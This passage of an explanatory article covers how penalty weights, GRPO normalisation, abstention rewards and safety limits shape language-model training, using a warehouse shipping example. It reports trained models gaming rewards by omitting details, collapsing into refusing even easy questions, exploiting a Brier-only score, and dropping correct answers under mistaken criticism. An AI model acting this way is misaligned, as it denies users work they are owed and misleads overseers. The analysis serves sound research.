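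The best evidence that division can undo a severity weight comes from driving. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, trained a model to plan a car's path in simulation. Their reward dropped to zero after a collision, so it already put safety above comfort and speed. But nearly 80 percent of the groups contained no safety violation, and dividing by the small differences in those groups gave minor matters such as comfort as much influence as collisions. The table shows scores out of 100:

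| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Making progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |

GRPO improved the overall score but made collisions more frequent. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by the same constant for every group corrected this, with some loss of progress. The same arithmetic applies to a text model, though the model may behave differently.

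Removing the division doesn't always help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Without the division, the model's correctness improved as much as it did with their own method, GDPO, but the model didn't learn the format reliably. GDPO scores each kind of reward separately within the group and then adds the scores. In the group with one "catrons" and one "Oregon", each of those two texts would get −2.65 for its own error and +0.38 for avoiding the other, for a total of −2.27. The text with the misspelling is no longer rewarded, but both errors count the same until the developer multiplies each score by a weight. With a weight of 1 for the misspelling and 25 for "Oregon", the misspelled text scores above zero again.

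Liu and colleagues also found that weights can fail when one goal is much easier than another, because the model may improve on the easy one whatever the weights are. Rewarding the easy goal only when the model had achieved the harder one worked better. In the warehouse, that would mean giving points for spelling only if the destination is right.

A third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains texts for many orders. For the earlier policy with penalties of 1 and 25, that is about 3.5, so a lone "catrons" scores −0.25 and a lone "Oregon" −6.3. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a popular training library, lists all three settings and warns that without division the size of the updates depends directly on the scale of the rewards. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trained models to recommend products, one run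 that divided by each group's spread collapsed after about 850 updates, with drift rising from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by the batch's spread allowed steady improvement. With another model, though, dividing by the group's spread gave better results, so developers have to test the choice. For severity weights, the batch's spread or a fixed constant is the safer starting point, because both preserve the ratio between a lone minor error and a lone grave one.

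### Limits on each update

GRPO and PPO both limit how far one batch of texts can move the model. With a common setting of 0.2, a text with a negative score stops lowering a token's probability once that probability has fallen by a fifth. If "Oregon" has a probability of 2 percent, the faulty text can lower it to about 1.6 percent before the next batch, whether the score is −3 or −350. A larger penalty reaches that limit in fewer steps, but a single oversized step can still overshoot it, because the limit acts only after the probability has moved.

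Developers can also limit the reward. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of the documentation for another training library, describes a setting that rescales rewards and cuts off values outside a chosen range. With a floor of −10, penalties of 25 and 400 both become 10, and correcting one of two grave errors does not raise the reward, as with translate5's floor of zero. Rescaling the range from −400 to 0 into −1 to 0 preserves the ratio between penalties but reduces the penalty for a misspelling to 0.0025, a difference that small inconsistencies in the judge's scores could easily hide.

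Multiplying every penalty by ten may change less than expected, because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels most of a common factor. The factor still weakens the term that discourages drift, since raising all penalties tenfold has the same effect in the exponential formula as cutting β to a tenth. GRPO also cancels the factor, because it divides the rewards in a group by their spread. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that these rewards become more alike as the model settles on one text, so dividing by their spread gives the reward more influence relative to the drift term.

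### Noisy updates and empty fields

A heavy penalty on an infrequent error makes training noisy. If 2 percent of texts name the wrong state and each loses 400 points, the average reward of a batch of 64 texts varies by about 7 points by chance. Eliminating every misspelling would raise that average by only 0.1. Reducing the noise to 0.1 would take about 313,000 texts, compared with 56 if the penalty for a wrong state were 5. The model may therefore learn almost nothing about spelling until it stops naming wrong states.

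Heavy penalties can also make a model omit details to avoid errors. Suppose the starting model leaves out the state once in 1,000 instructions and the judge doesn't penalise omissions. A policy that always left it out would have a drift of ln 1,000 = 6.9, so with β at 0.04 the charge for drift would be only 0.28 points. The omission would save 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per instruction if "Oregon" had a penalty of 5, and 0.5 points if the penalty were 25. With the heavier penalty, never naming a state would score better than the starting model, despite the drift charge meant to prevent such changes.

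This happens in practice. The steeper severity weights in the image-caption experiment nearly doubled the number of missing facts. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with a penalty of 5 for wrong answers declined to answer one example problem on every attempt. A small model that Che and colleagues trained with such a penalty almost stopped answering within ten updates, even on questions it could still answer correctly.

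### Hints that did harm

Too large a penalty can have the opposite effect and make a model too bold. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to help larger ones answer questions about images. It writes a short hint, such as a reminder to compare two similar objects, which the larger model reads before answering. The researchers trained it with GRPO in groups of eight, with three larger models answering each question. A hint's reward was the average of three outcomes:

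| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |

Hou and colleagues argue that giving the same penalty of 1 to answers that stayed wrong and answers that went from right to wrong created an "over-commit pressure". Assertive hints occasionally led to a correct answer on a hard question, but the assertive style spread to questions the larger models already got right, where it did harm. The researchers therefore lowered the penalty for an answer that stayed wrong from 1 to 0.5. They chose this value after trying several on a validation set, and nearby values led to similar rates of harm.

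With equal penalties, correcting a wrong answer gains 2 points, while spoiling a right answer loses only 1 point. Suppose a bold hint has a 30 percent chance of correcting one model's answer and a 50 percent chance of spoiling another's. Compared with a hint that changes nothing, it gains 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 points on average, summed over both models. With the lower penalty, a correction gains only 1.5 points, so the bold hint loses 0.05 points on average.

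Under GRPO, lowering the penalty can only affect questions that some of the larger models got right and others got wrong. If all three were wrong to begin with, the lower penalty shifts and shrinks every reward in the group in the same way, so subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives the same scores as before. If all eight hints fail equally, they all score zero. This doesn't fit Hou and colleagues' account of a strong negative signal on hopeless questions, but the reward gaps still explain why a lower penalty would discourage bold hints.

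The researchers also changed the mix of questions. All three larger models already answered about 71 percent of the training questions correctly, and on these a hint can only do harm. The researchers tried shares of 30, 40, 50 and 70 percent and settled on 50. Changing the number of examples on which an error can occur is another way to weight it.

The researchers reported corrections and harm separately:

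| Larger model | Wrong answers corrected, before and after reinforcement learning | Right answers spoiled, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.2% and 49.4% | 8.0% and 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.2% and 61.7% | 4.1% and 3.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 40.8% and 45.8% | 4.4% and 4.0% |

For Claude, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the share of wrong answers that were corrected. Overall accuracy rose only because hints turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. The comparison covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lowering one penalty.

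### Choosing the numbers

A developer can set penalties for the warehouse as follows.

1. Write down what each error costs the people it affects, in dollars. Include missing and vague destinations.

2. Start with penalties in proportion to these costs, divided by a constant that brings the largest down to a few points. Dividing by 80 gives 5 for "Oregon" and 0.0125 for "catrons". This puts almost no pressure on spelling, which may suit the clerk but not the program that rejects unknown words.

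3. Run a few invented groups through the scoring code before training: one with a lone misspelling, one with a lone wrong state, one with both and one with no errors. If the lone errors get the same score, the algorithm has erased the severity weights, and changing the penalties won't help until the developer changes the divisor.

4. Do a short trial run. Sudden drift, large swings in reward between batches and shrinking texts are signs of trouble. If they appear, or if misspellings multiply, compress the penalties. Square roots turn 1 and 400 into 1 and 20. The formula 1 + ln(cost) turns them into 1 and 7, which is just low enough that a misspelling scores about zero in a group of eight with one wrong state. Gentle steps also did best in the comparison of severity maps for translation, although that experiment measured average quality.

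5. Count every kind of error separately on orders that the model has not trained on, using people or a judge that played no part in training. Multiply the counts by the original dollar costs, not by the compressed penalties, and keep the model with the lowest total. Rewards from runs with different penalties are not comparable. The test has to be large enough, too. Detecting a fall in wrong states from 2 to 1 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 orders per model.

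6. Change one penalty at a time and repeat all the counts, since a heavier penalty for wrong states may produce more blank ones. Some developers automate part of this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training for search agents that adjusts the reward for declining according to how often the model declines in each batch. A similar rule could make blank destinations more expensive as they become more common. If raising the penalty for "Oregon" no longer reduces the number of wrong states, the orders may not contain the answer, and a still larger penalty will only make the model more evasive.

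## When should a system ask or decline instead of risking a costly mistake?

When an order lists only "Portland", a heavier penalty for mistakes can't help the system determine the state. The system can still avoid a mistake by calling the customer, leaving the field blank or declining to write the instruction. Researchers call all of these abstention. Each has drawbacks, so the system needs a rule for when abstaining is better than risking a mistake.

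### The price of a phone call

A wrong destination costs 400 dollars and a call to the customer costs 2. If the system's best guess has a chance p of being wrong, writing it down costs 400p dollars on average. Calling is cheaper when p is above 2/400, or 0.5 percent, so a system that is 99 percent sure of the state should still call.

With a for the price of asking and C for the cost of the error, the rule is

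ask if p > a / C

The threshold depends on who or what uses the output. For the program that prints labels unchecked, a wrong state costs 500 dollars. If a blank field stops that program and the delay costs 50 dollars, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of error (50/500), so the system should leave the state blank only when it is less than 90 percent sure.

One call can settle several doubts. Suppose there is a 0.3 percent chance that the state is wrong, and a 0.3 percent chance that the instruction lacks a necessary "Do not stack", an omission that would cost 380 dollars. The expected losses are 1.20 and 1.14 dollars. Neither is enough to justify a call, but the combined loss of 2.34 dollars is.

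Wrongly leaving out the stacking warning costs 380 dollars, and wrongly including it costs 20. A 2-dollar call is the cheapest choice when the chance that the customer wants the warning is between 0.53 percent and 90 percent. Below that range, leaving the warning out is cheapest, and above it, including the warning is. The 5 percent threshold worked out earlier applies only when nobody can call.

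These thresholds assume that asking settles the matter. If some chance of error p′ remains afterwards, the rule becomes

ask if p − p′ > a / C

If half the customers don't answer and the system then uses its guess, a call removes only half the risk, so the threshold for calling doubles to 1 percent.

A customer's reply can even make things worse if the customer is mistaken. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested how Gemini models react to mistaken criticism of correct answers to hard exam questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned the correct answer 70.2 percent of the time, and the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon did so 7.5 percent of the time. When the models recorded their evidence and confidence before reading the criticism, the rates fell to 14.9 and 6.2 percent. Under Bui's method, a model that receives a vague objection to a well-supported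 claim keeps the claim and asks what exactly is wrong. If the objection is specific, the model checks it. But the method counts a claim as well supported at 50 percent confidence or more, however serious a mistake would be.

### Turning the rule into a score

In the warehouse, a correct instruction costs nothing, a call costs 2 dollars and a wrong state costs 400 dollars. If we score these outcomes as 0, −2 and −400, adding 2 to each score and dividing by 2 gives 1, 0 and −199. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best, so a test or a training reward can use the new scores directly.

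More generally, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with a probability c of being correct earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is above zero when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be

λ = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
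| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.995 | 199 |

At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with 80 percent confidence therefore earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with 95 percent confidence earns half a point on average. Che and colleagues trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors.

The 0 points for abstaining represent the value of whatever happens next, which can vary. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a model that can stop partway through its reasoning and hand the question over. The reward for stopping represents the value of the fallback. For the warehouse, the fallback would be a clerk with a telephone.

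### Do common tests reward guessing?

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so their confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know", which earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral thesis, all wrong.

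Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for it, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, and the penalty for errors in the instructions of the main tests, as some school examinations have done. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The same model could then guess at an answer when t is 0 and decline to give one when t is 0.9.

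Their proof is sound, but it only identifies which answer earns the most points on a test. It doesn't measure how much developers' pursuit of those points causes false statements in use. Their analysis also traces many errors to the first stage of training, where a fact that appears only once is hard to learn, and better tests would not remove that cause.

A more serious objection, when mistakes have unequal costs, is that the score has only three outcomes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish between errors of different size, so "catrons" and "Oregon" would both count as wrong. They say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm but call this impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a good reason for a public test to state an arbitrary threshold, but not for a warehouse, which knows its users and can see from its freight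 bills what mistakes cost.

Their definition of an error also excludes cases that depend on information outside the prompt, such as which kind of phone a user meant. An order that says only "Portland" is such a case.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A stated threshold helps only if models act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. A higher threshold should increase abstention, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

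Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold for answering barely affected whether they answered. An ordinary program can reliably compare the probability with the threshold, so the program should make that comparison instead of the model.

Frontier models did somewhat better. Moon describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four of these models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

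### Training with three outcomes

Developers can build the penalty into the reward instead of stating it in the prompt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, and trained two models with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward that treated an admission of uncertainty as an error. All the training questions came from CRAG, and the table shows averages over CRAG and three other collections.

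| Model | Wrong: before, right-or-wrong, three-way | Correct: before, right-or-wrong, three-way |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with search results | 54.1%, 47.7%, 18.8% | 37.7%, 52.2%, 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without | 53.1%, 63.3%, 20.5% | 32.1%, 36.7%, 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with search results | 46.5%, 50.1%, 14.6% | 38.6%, 47.9%, 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without | 61.4%, 70.6%, 12.9% | 22.7%, 28.6%, 18.6% |

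The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every case, but it also produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward. Ranking by correct answers alone would therefore put the right-or-wrong version first every time, which supports Kalai and colleagues' complaint. If each wrong answer loses even 0.3 points, the three-way version ranks first.

These models are still far less reliable than a warehouse needs. When given search results, the three-way Llama model was right on about 70 percent of the questions it answered. If a wrong answer loses more than about 2.4 points, declining every question would score higher than the model did.

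Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, with Llama and search results on CRAG. They judged 0 the best of the three, using a score that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. With a subtraction of 3, the order changes:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer loses 1 | Score if it loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
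| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

A developer who copied the neutral reward into a system with higher stakes would get too many wrong answers.

### Does the penalty follow the stakes?

*TruthRL* uses the same reward for every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the value of "I don't know" adjustable, but still applies one setting to all questions.

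*TIAR* (2026) gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions. Abstaining earns 1 point if all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. This teaches the model to decline what it can't do, but the reward doesn't account for the cost of a mistake. Abstaining on an order for lamps earns the same as abstaining on an equally hard-to-read order for towels, even if a mistake on one would cost more.

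*Abstain-R1* (2026) tests a penalty for declining answerable questions. Without it, the model declined these questions more often, and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5. In a warehouse, this penalty would represent the cost of a needless call, and leaving it out would set that cost to zero.

The training runs in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) come closer to a setting where the stakes vary. The prompt states a threshold, which determines the penalty for an error in the reward. In a control group, the stated thresholds vary in the same way but the reward always uses a threshold of 0.75, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the penalty. Earlier results with varying penalties were mixed. According to Moon's review, a single model trained in *Honesty over Accuracy* responded only weakly to the stated penalty, but separate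 models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties.

None of these experiments bases the penalty on the harm that a wrong answer to the particular question would do. Yu and colleagues varied the exam rewards with a question's value, but gave zero for both a wrong answer and a blank one. A warehouse could vary the penalty by order, setting it to C/a − 1. This gives the 199 points worked out above for a wrong state that costs 400 dollars, and 9 points for an error that costs 20 dollars.

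### When a model stops answering

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Before training, about 70 percent of the model's answers were right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. The model kept answering at a quarter of the break-even penalty, but at four times the break-even penalty it declined at least 99 percent of the problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

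A good decision rule would have kept answering those easy problems, since the higher penalty requires only 90 percent confidence. Che and colleagues explain why training can fail to produce such a rule. A network can't adjust how likely it is to answer one question without affecting others, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. As answers become rarer, the model has fewer examples from which to learn that easy questions are worth answering. The drift penalty, which should pull the model back, weakens at the same rate.

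They tested the explanation by removing only the rewards for hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In one run with a larger model, answering recovered after a collapse, but only after more than 6,000 updates. The average reward doesn't reveal such a collapse, because it rises towards zero as the model stops giving wrong answers. A developer has to track the share of questions the model answers, especially among those it is known to get right.

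According to Che and colleagues, this kind of collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. They suggest that *TruthRL* may have avoided it because its penalty was only 1 and its training data may have let answering gain points on average. That explanation fits the runs with search results better than the runs without them. Without search results, Qwen gave more wrong than right answers on CRAG before training, yet it still answered about a third of the questions afterwards. So an average loss may be necessary for a collapse, but it doesn't always cause one.

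GRPO also distorts the threshold once a model declines most of the time. If seven of eight attempts abstain, the size of the penalty cancels out, as it does for a lone error. Right and wrong answers then have equal and opposite effects on training, which favours answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 199 would therefore produce a threshold of 50 percent instead of the intended 99.5 percent.

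### Training confidence instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and reports a confidence c, and a separate program decides afterwards whether to use the answer. Training rewards correct answers and also subtracts

(c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score, and it favours honest reports. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, reporting 0.9 loses 0.09 points on average, reporting 1 loses 0.10 and reporting 0.5 loses 0.25.

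Training with the Brier score still needs a reward for correct answers. With the Brier score alone, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right could raise its score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rewards and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers.

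In Che and colleagues' runs with a small model, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the share of questions the system would answer rose from 47 to about 80 percent. They read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component. Training a model to state its confidence in words may be harder. When Moon tried this with one open model, two of the three trained versions reported 29 percent confidence for nearly every answer.

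A company can change the confidence threshold without retraining, as with Elkan's method of applying costs after training. It could require 99.5 percent confidence where a mistake costs 400 dollars and 90 percent where it costs 20 dollars.

### Choosing the cheapest of several texts

A confidence score helps decide whether to use a single text. If a system can generate several, it can also compare the penalty each would incur if another were correct. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this by sampling texts from the model, treating them as possible correct answers, and choosing the one with the lowest expected penalty.

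Suppose a customer's handwriting is hard to read and the system samples ten instructions. Six are version A, three are version B and one is version C:

- A: "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine."
- B: "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Maine. Do not stack."
- C: "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Oregon. Do not stack."

A wrong state costs 400 dollars, a missing warning 380 and an unnecessary one 20. If two mistakes occur together, their costs add up.

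| Text written | Cost if A is right (60%) | Cost if B is right (30%) | Cost if C is right (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 380 | 780 | 192 dollars |
| B | 20 | 0 | 400 | 52 dollars |
| C | 420 | 400 | 0 | 372 dollars |

Of the three texts, the system should write version B, although the model produced A twice as often. If every mistake counted as one error, A would be the better choice, with an average of 0.5 errors against 0.7 for B, so the choice depends on the severity weights. The system can also consider a fourth option, calling the customer, which costs 2 dollars and is better than writing any of the three texts.

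The method can miss unlikely readings that matter. A reading with a probability of 0.5 percent is enough to justify a call, but ten samples would include it only about 5 percent of the time. Training can also remove useful variety from the samples. Wei and colleagues tested majority voting, which picks the most common of several sampled answers. Before training, taking more samples led to fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. After ordinary fine-tuning or right-or-wrong reinforcement learning, the models almost never abstained, and voting reduced wrong answers much less.

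### Fifty dollars against 42 cents

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies the asking rule to a system that drafts replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer, such as a reply addressed to the wrong person, costs 50 dollars. Having a senior employee review a correct draft costs 42 cents, or about 30 seconds' pay. Review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 0.42/50, or 0.84 percent.

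Munigety assumes an error rate of 2 percent, so a thousand unreviewed drafts would contain 20 errors, which cost 1,000 dollars in total. Reviewing every draft would cost 420 dollars, if the reviewers missed nothing. Munigety calculates that a monitor that flags suspicious drafts based on the model's internal activity would reduce the cost to 8.96 dollars. This figure leaves out the time spent reviewing correctly flagged drafts, which would add about 8 dollars.

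The arithmetic is a useful example to follow, but the savings are hypothetical because Munigety assumed all the costs and the error rate. The model was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. The monitor had to recognise when a particular name was the right next word in sentences built from a template. GPT-2 chose the right name for every prompt in an initial check, so the monitor's 99 percent detection rate doesn't come from catching real mistakes.

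### How accurate does the confidence have to be?

Suppose a model reports 99.9 percent confidence on orders where it is right only 97 percent of the time. The expected loss appears to be 40 cents, so under the rule the warehouse skips the 2-dollar call, although the real expected loss is 12 dollars. If the model instead reports 98 percent confidence on orders where it is right 99.9 percent of the time, the warehouse pays 2 dollars for a call to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents.

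Small errors in a model's confidence matter most when the threshold for acting without asking is close to 100 percent. To be about 95 percent sure that orders placed without asking go wrong less than 0.5 percent of the time, a company would have to check about 600 of them and find no mistakes. For some orders, the company may prefer to require a check however confident the model is.

Correcting a model's confidence with labelled examples helps if the examples resemble the questions the model will face. Moon asked models whether their own answers were true, converted the replies into probabilities and had a program decide whether to answer by comparing each probability with a threshold. With labels from the same set of questions, the program answered 46 percent of them at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At 0.5, it scored clearly higher than the models did when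 they decided for themselves whether to answer.

When Moon fitted the correction using labels from one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the program answered 29 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than if it had declined them all. When the two collections were swapped, the correction was too cautious but still useful. A warehouse that corrects its model's confidence on printed orders should therefore redo the correction for handwritten orders before accepting them.

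### Asking too often

Errors by Model A from the first worked example cost 42 cents per instruction. Calling about every order would cost 2 dollars per order, nearly five times as much as the mistakes it prevents. Calls make sense for that model only if its confidence separates the doubtful orders from the rest.

The 2 dollars may also be too low, because they cover the clerk's time but not the annoyance to the customer. If each needless call had a 0.1 percent chance of driving away a customer worth 5,000 dollars in profit, it would cost 7 dollars on average, and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 1.75 percent. Customers who get many such calls may also start saying yes without listening, so each call would remove less of the risk and the threshold would rise further.

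Better questions can save time and make calls more effective. "Maine or Oregon?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Is this order correct?" The system can also look up the customer's address before calling, and ask all its questions about an order in one call. If the warehouse records the answer, the customer's next order for "Portland" may not need a call.

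## What if an error is too rare or too grave for a weight?

A confidence threshold prompts a call to the customer only when the model's reported confidence is low. Suppose a model drops the "not" from "Do not stack" once in 10,000 instructions, and its reported confidence is still very high. Nobody calls the customer, and a heavier penalty in training may not help, because the mistake may never occur during training. Suppose also that the cartons contain glass bottles of acid instead of lamps, and a clerk who stacks them may be seriously burned.

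### One in 10,000

If an error occurs in a text with probability p, a sample of n texts contains no such error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An error that occurs in one text in 10,000 is therefore absent from a sample of 1,000 texts about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning penalises only texts that the model writes, so about nine in ten training runs of 1,000 texts never penalise this error, whether its weight is 5 or 5 million. Training against similar mistakes may still reduce it, but this isn't guaranteed.

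Tests have the same problem. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, that chance is 5 percent when p is close to 3/n, and lower for any higher p.

| True error rate | Chance that 1,000 trials show no error | Clean trials needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
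| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of checks needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. At the 42 cents per review that Munigety assumed, 30,000 checks cost 12,600 dollars, and the reviewers must catch every error. The result holds only for this version of the model and this mix of orders, so a retrained model has to be tested again.

A small test can reveal more if it records probabilities as well as outcomes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test question, even when the answer it gave was harmless. Much of the risk lay in a few questions, and the highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of questions. Suppose a model drops the "not" with a probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) on the riskiest 1 percent of orders, and at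 least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) on the riskiest 0.1 percent. The method assumes that the exponent, which shrank by a third from 6 to 4, shrinks by another third each time the share of orders falls tenfold. That gives a probability of about one in 460 for the riskiest order in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues mainly tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but an error of that size could mean 1,000 burned clerks when the forecast was 100. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those the model will get in use.

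### When no number of good texts makes up for one bad one

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

No finite weight can make one burned clerk count for more than any number of misspellings. If a burn counts as much as 10 million misspellings, a policy that causes one more burn but avoids 11 million misspellings gets the better score. An infinite penalty doesn't work either. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost every possible text, so every policy would have an infinite average penalty, and we couldn't use the score to tell which policy was safer.

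Taken literally, "not even once" would also require closing the warehouse, since any truck that leaves the yard might kill someone. A company has to settle for a very low rate of deaths and refuse to accept a higher one in exchange for gains elsewhere.

### A limit instead of a price

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm and let training work out the weight. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and for harmfulness separately, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned to predict helpfulness. A second model, the cost model, learned to predict harm, with scores above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Training then sought the highest average reward for which the average cost stayed within the limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it, each text's score is

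reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ is a severity weight that training adjusts as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method beyond text, gives the rule for updating it:

new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed. Suppose the warehouse allows one wrong state per 1,000 instructions, and a wrong state has a cost of 1. With λ at 1, α at 10 and 2 percent of the states wrong, ln λ rises by 10 × 1 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.19, so λ goes to 1.21. It keeps rising while the model exceeds the limit. If λ has reached 20 by the time the error rate falls to 0.05 percent, the next step lowers it to about 18. The company never has to decide how many misspellings equal one wrong state, but it does have to choose the limit.

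Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the other's expense, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, which is still about one answer in 41. The multiplier accounts for only part of this drop, because the researchers also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had led to harmful answers.

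The method also works poorly for rare errors. If the limit is one error in 100,000 texts and the true rate is one in 10,000, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 texts contain no error, so the multiplier falls after most batches and jumps after the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with a stated probability. If that guarantee rests on counting failures, the 3/n rule applies to it too.

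A limit on the average leaves another gap, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. The model passes, although the second answer is harmful. They therefore count every cost below zero as zero, so that a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one, and they never let the multiplier fall. The table shows the share of safe answers from two small models:

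| | Before | Safe RLHF | Peng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, judged by the cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, judged by the cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, judged by GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

GPT-4's judgments are better evidence than the cost model's, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. GPT-4's judgments also favour the new method, but they class far more answers as unsafe, perhaps partly because GPT-4 was given a different mix of prompts.

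In the warehouse, an error count can't go below zero, but a limit on the average still allows errors to be concentrated in one kind of instruction. A model could often leave out "not" in instructions about acid and still meet a limit of one missing "not" per 1,000 instructions, as long as it never made the mistake with towels. The warehouse therefore needs a separate limit for acid.

### Training on the worst outcomes

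Instead of limiting the average, a developer can train on the worst outcomes directly. Conditional value at risk, a measure that finance also uses, is the average outcome in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1 percent. It can reverse a ranking:

| Errors in 1,000 instructions | Average cost | Average cost of the worst ten |
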